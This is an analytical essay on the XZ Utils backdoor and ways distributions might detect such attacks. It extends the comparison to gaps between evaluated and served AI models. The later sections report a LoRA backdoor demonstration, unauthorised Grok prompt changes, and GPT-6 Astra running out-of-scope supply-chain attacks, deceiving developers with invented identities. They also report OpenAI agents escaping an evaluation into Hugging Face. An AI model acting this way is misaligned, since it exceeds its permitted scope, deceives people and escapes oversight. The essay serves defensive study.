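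Developers disagreed about whether serial numbers work this way. Simon McVittie of Debian explained that they let autoreconf upgrade old macros without downgrading new ones, which is why an attacker would care about them. James (2024), in *Update on the distro-backdoor-scanner effort*, objected that "it doesn't work that way" and quoted the Automake manual. According to the manual, nobody should expect the force option to replace macros that a project has modified. The Fedora test suggests that both were partly right, because the serial number decides which copy stays, as McVittie wrote, and the force option does not override it.

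Jover (2024), in *autoreconf --force seemingly does not forcibly update everything*, reported the behaviour as a possible bug two days after the disclosure. Automake and Gnulib developers answered that it was intentional, because a forced downgrade could remove a fix that the project needs.

A distribution can avoid this by deleting the macro files before it runs autoreconf. But many projects, including Debian's package tool dpkg, keep their own macros in the same folder, and their builds fail without them. Somebody therefore has to decide for each package which macro files are the project's own work and which are copies. A hostile maintainer could exploit this by renaming an altered macro and presenting it as original work.

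Distributions also differ in when they regenerate build scripts. Ricardo Wurmus, a Guix developer quoted in *backdoor injection via release tarballs combined with binary artifacts* (2024), explains that Guix's standard build does this only if the archive has no configure script. XZ's archives had one, so Guix would normally have used it unchanged.

Russo suggested a program that would run autoreconf, exclude any files it changed, and compare the remaining files in the archive with those in the repository. Jover replied that autoreconf would have left gettext.m4 and build-to-host.m4 unchanged, so someone would still have had to read both by hand. Although he considers himself fluent in this kind of code, he thought build-to-host.m4 would have looked harmless to him at a quick read.

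I think the idea is better than Jover suggests. The filter would have removed the configure script and other bulky files, leaving a much shorter list that still included the altered file. It would have worked even better if the program had then compared each remaining macro file with its original.

A simpler check proposed by Jacob Bachmeyer would have found nothing, because the malicious object file appeared only during compilation. Going by early reports, he had suggested looking for object files after the configure script had run but before compilation, when there should be none. Biscuolo quotes his message in the Guix thread *Backdoor in upstream xz-utils*.

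### Recreating the archive from the tag

A project can make its archives reproducible, so that anyone who follows the published steps from the tagged commit gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Malka reports that the database project PostgreSQL has done this. Its archives can still include manual pages and a ready-made configure script, because outsiders can check that these came from the public source.

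Rebuilding the XZ 5.6.1 archive from its tag and comparing it with the published one would have exposed the altered file without anyone having to read 80,000 lines. The rebuilt archive would have contained the ordinary build-to-host.m4, so the hashes of the two archives would have differed. A comparison of their contents would then have listed only the altered macro file and the configure script made from it.

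Each project has to specify the exact version of every tool involved, because gettext 0.21 and 0.22.4 produce different archives from the same commit. It also has to remove accidental differences, such as the changing timestamps in XZ's PDF documents. Most projects haven't done this, and Malka expects adoption to be slow.

Making release archives reproducible also depends on the maintainer, who may be the attacker. Jia Tan handled XZ's releases in early 2024 and could have left the archives unreproducible. Outsiders can check the archives if an honest maintainer adopts the practice, but most projects don't, so an unreproducible archive is almost no evidence of dishonesty. That would change only if distributions refused archives they could not recreate.

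*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how many packages such a rule would reject. The study examined 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby. For each package, a program looked for the source commit, rebuilt the package from it with the standard tools and compared the result with the published file. The program accepted differences in things like timestamps, documentation and package descriptions.

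Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. The most common obstacle was finding the right commit. Most of the remaining mismatches came from unrecorded tool versions, files generated by automated release systems, and changes to the source before packaging. At these rates, a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, and a distribution that rejected every mismatch would lose a large share of legitimate packages. That share is probably larger than these figures suggest, because they exclude packages with no link to a public repository.

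Solarin and colleagues chose not to rerun each project's own release scripts, because an attacker may have altered those too. Any reproducible archive carries this risk, since if the published steps include a malicious script, everyone who follows them gets the same malicious archive. But the script would have to be somewhere others could read it, unlike Jia Tan's altered macro.

Registries have started to rely on attestations, which are signed statements that a package came from a particular commit and build script. If an outside service builds the package and signs the statement, a maintainer can't secretly add a file from a personal computer. According to *SoK*, npm introduced attestations in early 2023 and PyPI in late 2024. Solarin and colleagues found them on only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry.

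Projects could also keep generated files out of the main archive. One suggestion to GNU developers was to have "make dist" produce two archives, one identical to the tagged files and one containing only the generated files. *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs?* proposes a minimal, reproducible archive for distributions that prefer to generate the build files themselves. The proposal to remove generated files from PHP's archives, which Biscuolo quotes, goes further and offers no ready-made alternative. Its author thinks users shouldn't have to choose between regenerating the build files and trusting the ones they received.

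Under any of these arrangements, build-to-host.m4 would not have belonged in the archive of tagged files. *Towards reproducible minimal source code tarballs?* anticipates the obvious objection that distributions could skip the special archives and take the source directly from the repository.

### Building from the repository

A distribution that had built 5.6.1 from its tag would have got a clean library, as Freund did when he built from GitHub's archive. Its users would have been protected without anyone inspecting anything, but the distribution would not have learned that the release archive was malicious, so nobody would have raised an alarm.

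Felix Lechner argued for this in the Guix thread, which Prior (2024) started on the day of the disclosure. John Kehayias, who works on Guix's security, agreed that the project should move in that direction but said there were hurdles. Distributions have several practical difficulties besides the circular dependency that NixOS faced.

According to another message in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, some build tools read version numbers and lists of tracked files from the Git history, which a plain snapshot leaves out. Gompa (2024), in *Should we stop distributing source tarballs?*, writes that many distributions can't easily use Git as a source for their packages. Jover was also reluctant to give up the signatures on uploaded archives. Projects can sign their tags instead, but distributions have to change their tools to check those signatures.

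In a discussion with Bunk about a new checking tool, the Arch Linux developer kpcyrd (2024) quotes Bunk's statement that Debian's preferred form of source was a release archive signed by the project, "NOT anything from git".

Debian has since been moving some of its packaging work towards Git with a service called tag2upload. A Debian developer signs a tag in the package's Git repository, and a Debian server makes the source package from the tagged files. Without the service, developers prepare source packages on their own computers, and those packages may not match what is in Git.

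The audit of XZ 5.8.1 found a trivial difference between the package Debian users received and Debian's public repository. In package 5.8.1-2, uploaded in October 2025, the timestamp in the list of changes is almost five minutes earlier than the one in the repository. The packager had probably edited the entry after uploading.

In the autumn of 2025, tag2upload was "getting more and more popular", according to Optimized by Otto, but Debian was still far from requiring packages to match their repositories. About 93% of its source packages were on its Git server. Important packages such as Bash were not in version control at all, and Debian's rules allowed that.

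Requiring tag2upload in 2024 might not have kept the backdoor out of Debian. The service links Debian's package to Debian's repository, but Jia Tan's change was in XZ's release archive and not in XZ's repository. Debian had imported the 5.6.0 archive, including the altered macro file, into its own repository, so a package made from a tag on that import would also have contained the backdoor. tag2upload helps with this sort of attack only if the packager starts from the project's own tagged commit.

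Jover had a more modest idea for checking the link that Jia Tan exploited. Each Debian package could name the commit that its source archive supposedly came from, and a program could then check that claim no matter how the files had reached Debian.

### How XZ Utils makes its releases now

XZ Utils has continued to release new versions, most recently 5.8.4 on 9 September 2026. The best evidence of how the project has packaged them since the attack is version 5.8.1, which the Debian audit examined in detail. For that version, the project still uploaded a signed archive containing many generated files, including a 274-line build-to-host.m4. The signature, made with Collin's key, is dated 3 April 2025.

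Collin also signs tags in the repository, and the audit verified his signature on the tag for 5.6.2, the first clean release in that series. The repository contains a file of hashes for the project's releases. But neither the signed tags nor the hashes prove that an archive came from the tag, and neither do the signatures on Jia Tan's archives.

The main protection is that Collin signs the archives himself. This is an improvement over February 2024, but someone with his key could still add a file to an archive without leaving a trace in the repository. Keeping the format makes sense because some users depend on the ready-made configure script. Reproducible archives could still include that script, and they would make an added file detectable.

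### Would the repository have exposed the trigger?

Each of these checks links what users build to what the public can review. Since the first days after the disclosure, developers have disagreed about how much such checks would have helped against a maintainer as patient as Jia Tan.

kpcyrd wanted Debian to stop accepting generated build files as source. If that would "force a future Jia Tan to commit their backdoor into git", where everybody could see it, kpcyrd would consider it a win. Russo gave a reason to expect better scrutiny there. Developers expect commits to be small, focused and well described, whereas nobody has such expectations of an archive. The thread that Prior started also contains a stronger claim, which Biscuolo quotes, that it is "pragmatically impossible" to review an archive prepared like XZ's.

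Bunk replied to kpcyrd by attaching the whole altered macro file. He asked whether kpcyrd could find the malicious part without reading anyone else's description, and whether kpcyrd would have found it without knowing it was there. He also pointed out that the file was in the form a programmer would edit, not generated code, so a rule against generated files might not have excluded it.

Jover took a similar view. He noted that most of the backdoor was already in the repository, and he saw little difference between smuggling something in through Git and through an archive. In his view, distributions have to trust the projects they package, and a hostile maintainer has too many ways to abuse that trust, such as overwhelming reviewers with commits. He also doubted that storing more of each project's history in Debian's own repositories would help, since merged histories offer many places to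 hide things.

XZ's history is good evidence for Bunk and Jover's position. The payload and the stray full stop were in the public repository for about a month, and apparently nobody questioned either before Freund's disclosure. According to Optimized by Otto, the commit that added the test files looked like ordinary sloppy work, and Jia Tan had added it directly to the main code without review. Russo conceded that he probably would not have paid close attention to a commit containing the altered macro.

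However, Bunk's test was harder than reviewing XZ's repository would have been, because he asked people to find the bad lines in an unfamiliar file. In the repository, the file itself would have been out of place, and Jia Tan would have needed a reason to add it.

Jia Tan could have avoided that problem by putting the trigger in a different build file that already belonged in the repository. Collin might still have read the change, but Russo's hope depends on a community that reviews commits, and XZ's only two maintainers were Collin and Jia Tan.

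The same argument arose over build tools on another mailing list, where a maintainer of several Autotools projects said most of them would have been immune to this attack. The maintainer added that a project using Meson, a newer build system, would be vulnerable if it was equally careless about files outside its repository. James accepted that such an attack could take many forms, but still thought it worthwhile to reduce the places where code can hide and to make review easier.

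I find James's position the most convincing. Because the trigger was in the release archive but not the repository, Collin could read every commit without coming across it, and Freund looked for the culprit in Debian. The attack could have been attempted without this mismatch, since a trusted maintainer could have tried to hide the trigger in the repository. A committed trigger might also have gone unnoticed at first, but anyone investigating XZ later could have found it in the project's history.

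Software might eventually catch some of what reviewers miss. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks both commits and releases for backdoors. Lily runs the new version of a program on many automatically generated inputs and records which types of request the program makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce from the same input.

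In tests by Kokkonis and colleagues, Lily detected backdoors in commits 90% of the time and in releases 83% of the time. It raised false alarms for 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. The researchers name three real attacks that Lily would probably have prevented, including the one on PHP in 2021. They discuss XZ but don't claim that Lily would have prevented it. Lily can detect a backdoor only if its random testing happens to produce an input that triggers it. The XZ backdoor responded only to messages signed with the attacker's private key, which random testing would practically never produce.

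## Building from both sources and comparing the programs

A distribution can also build XZ from both the release archive and the tagged commit, then compare the resulting libraries without having to read the source code. If XZ builds reproducibly and the extra files in the archive only save the builder some work, the two libraries should be identical. If they differ, somebody needs to find out why.

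The usual checks on reproducible builds would have missed the XZ backdoor because they build from the same source each time. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) describes a machine that rebuilds Arch's packages to test whether they are reproducible. It uncovered a security-relevant packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains certificates for websites. But a machine that rebuilt Debian's XZ 5.6.1 from the same release archive would normally have reproduced the backdoor and reported a match.

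### Two builds of XZ 5.6.1

In March 2025 Malka proposed using a different source for the second build. NixOS has to build XZ before it has Autoconf, so it depends on the uploaded archive for the first build. Once the bootstrap is over and Autoconf is available, NixOS could build XZ again from the repository and compare the result with the first copy.

To try this, Malka wrote a second build recipe for XZ 5.6.1. It fetched GitHub's snapshot of the tagged commit, ran XZ's setup script to generate the configure script, and compiled the program. A final step compared the new liblzma with the one from the ordinary build. He compared only this file, but says the same step could easily cover every program and library in the package.

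He examined the results in December 2024, judging by the timestamps in his logs. GitHub and XZ's website no longer offered the backdoored archive, but NixOS's cache still had a copy.

On the then-current version of NixOS, the two libraries were identical, as they should have been. Malka then repeated the comparison on a revision of NixOS's package collection that contained the backdoored 5.6.1, and the libraries were again identical. The trigger was in the archive, but the installer had not modified the library because NixOS makes neither Debian nor RPM packages.

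He then set RPM_ARCH, one of the two signs of a package build that the installer looked for, and this time the libraries differed:

| | Built from the repository | Built from the release archive |
|---|---|---|
| Size of liblzma | 210 KB | 258 KB |
| Names found only in this version | None | _cpuid, _get_cpuid and __tls_get_addr |

Malka's post shows the setting as RPM_ARCH = true, which can't be what he ran. According to the manual on nix.dev, Nix passes true to a build as the text "1". The installer that Cox lists in *The xz attack shell script* accepted only "x86_64". With "1" it would have changed nothing, and the libraries would have matched for a third time. Malka most likely used "x86_64" and simplified the recipe for publication. His listings aren't exact copies elsewhere either, since the comparison step is named compareArtifacts in the recipe and compareBins in the log.

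The 48 KB of extra code added only three new symbol names. One, __tls_get_addr, belongs to the GNU C library. Malka recognised another, _get_cpuid, from published reports on the backdoor, but those reports had not been published in February 2024, and it is normal for a compression library to check which features the processor supports.

The difference in size would have been much harder to explain, because building from the archive made liblzma almost a quarter larger when the archive's extra files should have added nothing. The increase is close to the 50 KB that had alarmed Freund in Debian's build.

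### Where the comparison has to run

The unmodified NixOS recipe produced a clean liblzma for NixOS users, so comparing the finished libraries correctly revealed no backdoor. Malka admits in a footnote that he would not have discovered the backdoor without changing the setting, and that his title is "a little bit catchy". He knew which setting to change only because other people had already analyzed the attack.

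The comparison has to take place in the environment that produces the programs people will use. NixOS could have run this test on every XZ release without finding anything to warn Debian's users about. Debian would have had to compare its own packages, built in the normal way with the debian/rules file present, and Fedora its own RPM packages. Both would have had to do so on x86-64, because the installer did not add the backdoor to builds for other processors.

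The comparison reads the library's bytes without running its code, so the conditions that the backdoor checked when sshd started would not have hidden it. The extra 48 KB was in the file whether or not the backdoor was active.

Another advantage of Malka's design, which he doesn't mention, is that one of the two libraries it compares is the one NixOS ships. If a distribution instead built the archive a second time just for the test, hostile build code might detect the test and leave out the backdoor. The timing bug that made the backdoor vanish from some of Freund's rebuilds could also have produced a clean copy by chance. When the shipped library matches the one built from the repository, neither problem matters, because the archive has added nothing to what users receive.

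A match between the two builds doesn't show that the repository is safe. If Jia Tan had committed the trigger to the repository, both builds would have contained the backdoor and the programs would have matched.

### How many packages build reproducibly

The comparison works only for programs that build reproducibly, since any others would differ with every build. To find out how many of NixOS's core packages qualify, Malka sampled 17 revisions of its package collection from 2017 to 2023. For each revision, he rebuilt the packages in the standard build environment, including the compiler and other basic tools that NixOS uses to build everything else.

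XZ was reproducible in all 17 revisions. In 12 of them, one or two other packages built successfully but were not reproducible. These were usually the same packages, such as the compiler gcc from 2017 to 2021 and the shell bash until 2019. Malka finds this encouraging because NixOS could turn on the comparison for packages with a good record and leave out the rest.

Building from both the release archive and the public repository and comparing the programs would work for XZ, but there are important exceptions. The test could not have covered gcc for about four years, and an attacker could gain far more from gcc than from XZ because gcc compiles so much other software.

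Malka's sample was part of a larger study, *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), which rebuilt 709,816 NixOS packages. The share that came out bit-for-bit identical rose from 69% in 2017 to 91% in 2023. About 15% of the packages that failed wrote the date into their output. Most of the changes that made a package reproducible did so by accident. Developers could presumably break reproducibility by accident too, so a distribution that relied on this test would have to keep running it.

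These figures come from building the same source twice. Getting identical output from two different sources is harder, because the build files in the archive and those generated from the repository must have the same effect on the program. Malka showed that liblzma meets this requirement, but his 17 revisions don't show how many other packages would. Some files, such as XZ's PDF documents, may never match, so a comparison of the whole package would have to ignore them.

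### Using the comparison in NixOS

Malka wants NixOS to apply the test to every package in its bootstrap that doesn't come from a trusted source archive. If the two builds differed, NixOS would hold back the update until a maintainer had investigated. He opened a pull request for XZ as a proof of concept. The research paper *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes the same scheme.

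A reader of LWN's coverage suggested a way to reduce the need for such a test. *A smaller, more trustable tarball* (epa, 2025) proposed that projects publish a minimal archive for use in the bootstrap, without documentation or test cases and perhaps with a short handwritten Makefile. Such an archive would be easier to audit, and for XZ it would have left out the test files that contained the payload.

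Another reader, farnz, replied that breaking the circular dependency would be better. Autoconf needs XZ only to run some of its own tests, so a distribution could build an untested Autoconf first and then use it to build XZ from the repository. Skipping those tests would not be enough for NixOS, because in Malka's listing its Autoconf package depends on XZ through the standard build environment. NixOS would also need to build Autoconf earlier and with fewer tools.

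A third reader, mathstuf, pointed out that XZ can also use CMake, which can build a minimal version of itself with a shell script and a compiler. A CMake build would have avoided the backdoor, but in 5.6.1 the stray full stop would have disabled the Landlock sandbox.

If NixOS keeps using the uploaded archive, the test relies on the first copy of XZ not interfering with the second build. NixOS uses that first copy to unpack the source code of other basic tools, and a malicious copy could in principle alter those tools so that the comparison found no difference. Ken Thompson described a related problem in a famous lecture, in which a compiler secretly inserts a backdoor into each new version of itself. Malka thinks such an attack would be too complex to worry about here. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes one that spreads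 by itself through a distribution's builds, so his assumption looks less safe than it did in 2025.

### Asking language models what changed between versions

A distribution can also compare a new version of a program with an older one. Many functions will have changed for good reasons, so somebody has to judge which changes look wrong. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) used language models to make this judgment in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*.

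Their system works in several steps:

1. A tool called Ghidriff compares the two compiled programs. It lists the functions that developers have added, removed or changed, and translates their machine code back into approximate source code.
2. A language model summarises each function. It starts with functions that don't call any others on the list, so it already has those summaries when it reaches the functions that call them.
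3. The model rates each function in five categories, such as its use of sensitive resources and its possible effect on confidential data. A formula combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 10.
4. A model reads about the five functions with the highest scores and labels the whole update malicious or benign.

For XZ, Udeshi and colleagues compared the liblzma libraries from versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0, which differed in 79 functions. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, and had each model judge both its own summaries and the other's:

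| Summaries written by | GPT-5's verdict | GPT-5 mini's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Malicious | Malicious |
| GPT-5 mini | Malicious | Benign |

Both models ranked the relevant malicious functions among the top five. GPT-5 mini's summaries contained enough information for GPT-5 to reach the correct verdict, but GPT-5 mini did not reach it itself.

One of GPT-5's summaries describes a function that does something extra only when a counter equals 1. This fits the counter that Freund saw when he traced the backdoor. GPT-5 called the behaviour "atypical for liblzma" and raised the possibility of crashes and of code designed to resist analysis. The published extracts would have given an investigator a good place to start, but they don't mention SSH or logins, or explain the attack.

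Nobody could have run this exact comparison when 5.6.0 came out in February 2024. Udeshi and colleagues call 5.4.7 a previous version, but the XZ project released it in May, two months after Freund's disclosure. A packager in February would have had to use 5.4.6, which would probably have worked about as well. GPT-5 also came out long after the attack became public, so its training data may have included information about the backdoor, although the functions it was given had lost their original names.

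The XZ result is a single known case, so it gives no error rate. Udeshi and colleagues also ran a larger test, inserting three kinds of malware into six open-source programs to produce 294 infected updates alongside 98 clean ones. With the same settings as in the XZ test, GPT-5 mini caught 58% of the infected updates, and 96% of its alarms were correct. When it also received each program's list of changes, the figures rose to 64% and 98%. The researchers did not run the full GPT-5 on this test because of the cost, so their work does not show how often that model would miss a backdoor or raise a false alarm.

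The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because three-quarters of the updates in the test were infected. The published figures imply that GPT-5 mini raised roughly eight false alarms on the 98 clean updates. At that rate, a distribution that checked 10,000 clean updates would get about 800 false alarms. Most of those in the test involved the cryptography library OpenSSL and the archiving program tar. Udeshi and colleagues think this is because the model flags cryptography and directory access as suspicious, but a distribution would particularly want to check programs that do these things.

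A distribution could reduce the false alarms by combining this system with Malka's comparison. It would build the same version from the archive and from the repository, and give the model only the functions that differed. For a reproducible program, there should normally be no differences, so the model would have few legitimate changes to misjudge. Comparing old and new versions would still be worthwhile, because it could catch a backdoor that a maintainer had committed to the repository. Malka's comparison would miss that backdoor because it would be in both builds.

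## How the AI model being served can differ from the one evaluated

Malka could build XZ twice and compare the results because the tagged source and the release archive were both public. Outsiders usually can't make a similar comparison for a commercial AI model because they can't get either the evaluated version or the served one. The developer keeps the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) that evaluators tested, and runs the served model on its own or rented machines, so users receive only the model's answers.

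The stages still line up fairly well:

| XZ Utils | AI model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Evaluated checkpoint | Anyone could read the repository, but outside evaluators usually just give a checkpoint questions and tasks |
| Release archive | Served model | Distributions kept copies of the archive, but users never hold the served model |
| Build step | Conversion, loading and configuration | Each distribution built XZ for itself, but the AI developer or a cloud provider does all of this work |
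| Maintainer who signs releases | Employee with deployment rights | Jia Tan could publish alone, but a company may require a colleague's approval |

This is only an analogy. Security companies have applied the idea of a software supply chain to AI, as in Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* and Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain*. They are concerned with models that somebody has corrupted, whether or not an evaluator ever tested a clean version.

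### Where a difference can enter

Evaluators often receive a model before its release, and the developer may keep training it afterward. The extra training might fix faults that the evaluators found, or improve the model at something they didn't test. Either way, the public gets different weights from the ones the evaluators tested.

A developer may also compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run. A common method, quantisation, rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Four bits per weight allow only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 GB at 16 bits per weight to 35 GB at 4 bits. The rounding usually does little harm to the answers, but it changes the model slightly, so test results for one version may not hold exactly for the other.

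Add-on weights can change a model without replacing its main file. The best-known type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. An add-on this small is easy to store and quick to attach, and a developer can use one to adapt a model for a particular customer. It can also carry a backdoor. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how Mada, working for the security company Aisle, used this type of add-on to put a backdoor into each of five models with publicly available weights. Each model still behaved normally outside the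 situations he had chosen. This was the company's own demonstration on models that Mada controlled, so it shows that the method works but not that anyone has used it on a commercial service.

A model's answers depend on its system prompt as well as its weights. The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer normally inserts before each conversation and the user doesn't see. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic published the prompts for its chat apps and logged changes to them, and that xAI regularly published Grok's. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic's commitment to publish prompts did not cover its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model, and its published prompts left out descriptions of the model's tools.

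Filters can also change what users receive. These are often classifiers, smaller models that look for dangerous requests or answers and block them. Their strictness can vary by user. OpenAI applies a more conservative boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the company's preparations for releasing its model GPT-6 Astra. Two people can therefore put the same question to what OpenAI calls the same model and be treated differently.

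The service has to send each request to a server, and sometimes to one of several models. An evaluator who tests one model thoroughly may learn little about a service that sends some requests to other models.

A developer can change the prompt, filters or routing without changing the evaluated weights. It could then truthfully say that it was still running the evaluated checkpoint, even though users were getting noticeably different behaviour.

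### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. The announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public website that ranks models using people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer.

The experimental version of Llama 4 came second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the model they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. When they tried the released version, they found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

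LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules, and said it would add the public version to the ranking. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customised "to optimize for human preference". The public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

The heise online headline *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* overstates what the article reports. LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions, and the name of Meta's entry included the word "Experimental". Meta misled people by failing to explain that the score did not apply to the model they could download, but it had not secretly replaced one model with another.

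Users could confirm the difference quickly because they had the released weights. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own service, users might still have noticed the missing emojis, but Meta could have attributed this to a new system prompt, and nobody outside the company could have checked.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI has reported several cases of unintended instructions reaching its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had changed the instructions without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, as Newsday reported.

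In the better-known case, on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Somebody had got around the company's required review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

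Of the documented cases, this one most resembles an insider bypassing review. However, xAI is the only source for it. The company did not name the person or explain how they avoided the review, and their motive is unknown. Grok's statement to a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible isn't evidence of what happened inside xAI. The change was easy to notice because it affected so many unrelated conversations. A prompt that altered Grok's answers on one obscure subject could have lasted much longer.

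In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that Grok's system depended on, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update added outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI tested the instructions by removing parts of them and identified the lines responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

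That line did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published since May, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Someone reviewing the public record would have missed it, as reviewers of XZ's repository missed the trigger. But nothing suggests that anyone at xAI hid it on purpose. If the instructions were outdated, as xAI said, the company may have stopped using them before it began publishing its prompts. Willison attributed the gap to xAI copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and recommended that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

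Both cases show that a few lines of text can change a served model's behaviour within hours, without any change to its weights. Neither shows that the served model differed from one evaluators had approved, because xAI didn't say whether anyone had tested Grok for safety with the earlier prompts.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains them in unusual detail.

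The first fault was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of active users of the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a consistently bad experience while others saw nothing wrong.

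The second was a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's chips for AI. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault is closest to XZ's build step, because it involved a compiler. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and separate software then picks one from among the likeliest. Here is how that software went wrong:

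1. Claude calculated the probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler moved some of the operations to 32-bit precision to save time.
2. Operations at different precisions could disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether.
3. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the precision problem, and removed the workaround.
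4. The workaround had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and certain numbers of requests processed together.

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The XZ backdoor also stayed inactive under some debuggers, but someone had designed it to do that. Since a bug and a backdoor can cause similar symptoms, different behavior under inspection is a reason to investigate a model but doesn't prove an attack.

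Anthropic attributed all three faults to infrastructure bugs alone. At least the second and third could occur with the same weights that evaluators had tested. The company had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups, but its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

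Nearly a month passed between the first fault and the first fix, and Anthropic investigated because users complained. It has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. These would help detect faults that lower quality in general, but a deliberate change that affected only a few chosen conversations could pass them.

### Evaluators who knowingly test another version

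The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests versions of advanced models that the public doesn't use, and says so. In a case study of alignment testing, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues call the model "Claude Opus 4.5 Preview" and describe it as a snapshot from before the release.

Evaluation results can change between checkpoints of the same model. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It never finished a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation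 in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to make the difference between 3 and 6 strong evidence of improvement. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance could produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on the second simulation makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model. Neither of its posts identifies the checkpoint Anthropic was serving to customers at the time, so readers had to guess how capable the available model was.

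AISI also tests models without their filters. Before GPT-6 Astra was released, it ran the model in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. The model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some of its methods resembled those used on XZ's mailing list. The model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

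The same was true of a harder test in December 2026, in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network called Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the tested models lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the disabled safeguards first among AISI's caveats. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI added that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that it had launched the model with stricter protections.

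Evaluators have good reason to turn the filters off. Testing with the filters on shows whether they block an attack, but reveals less about what the model could do if someone got past them. But results without filters describe a configuration most users will never use, so someone still has to test the complete service.

Developers also test AI models in configurations that differ from the ones they serve. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disabled its production safeguards as part of its testing procedure. The tested configuration was more dangerous than the one served, whereas with XZ the danger was in the release archives that users received.

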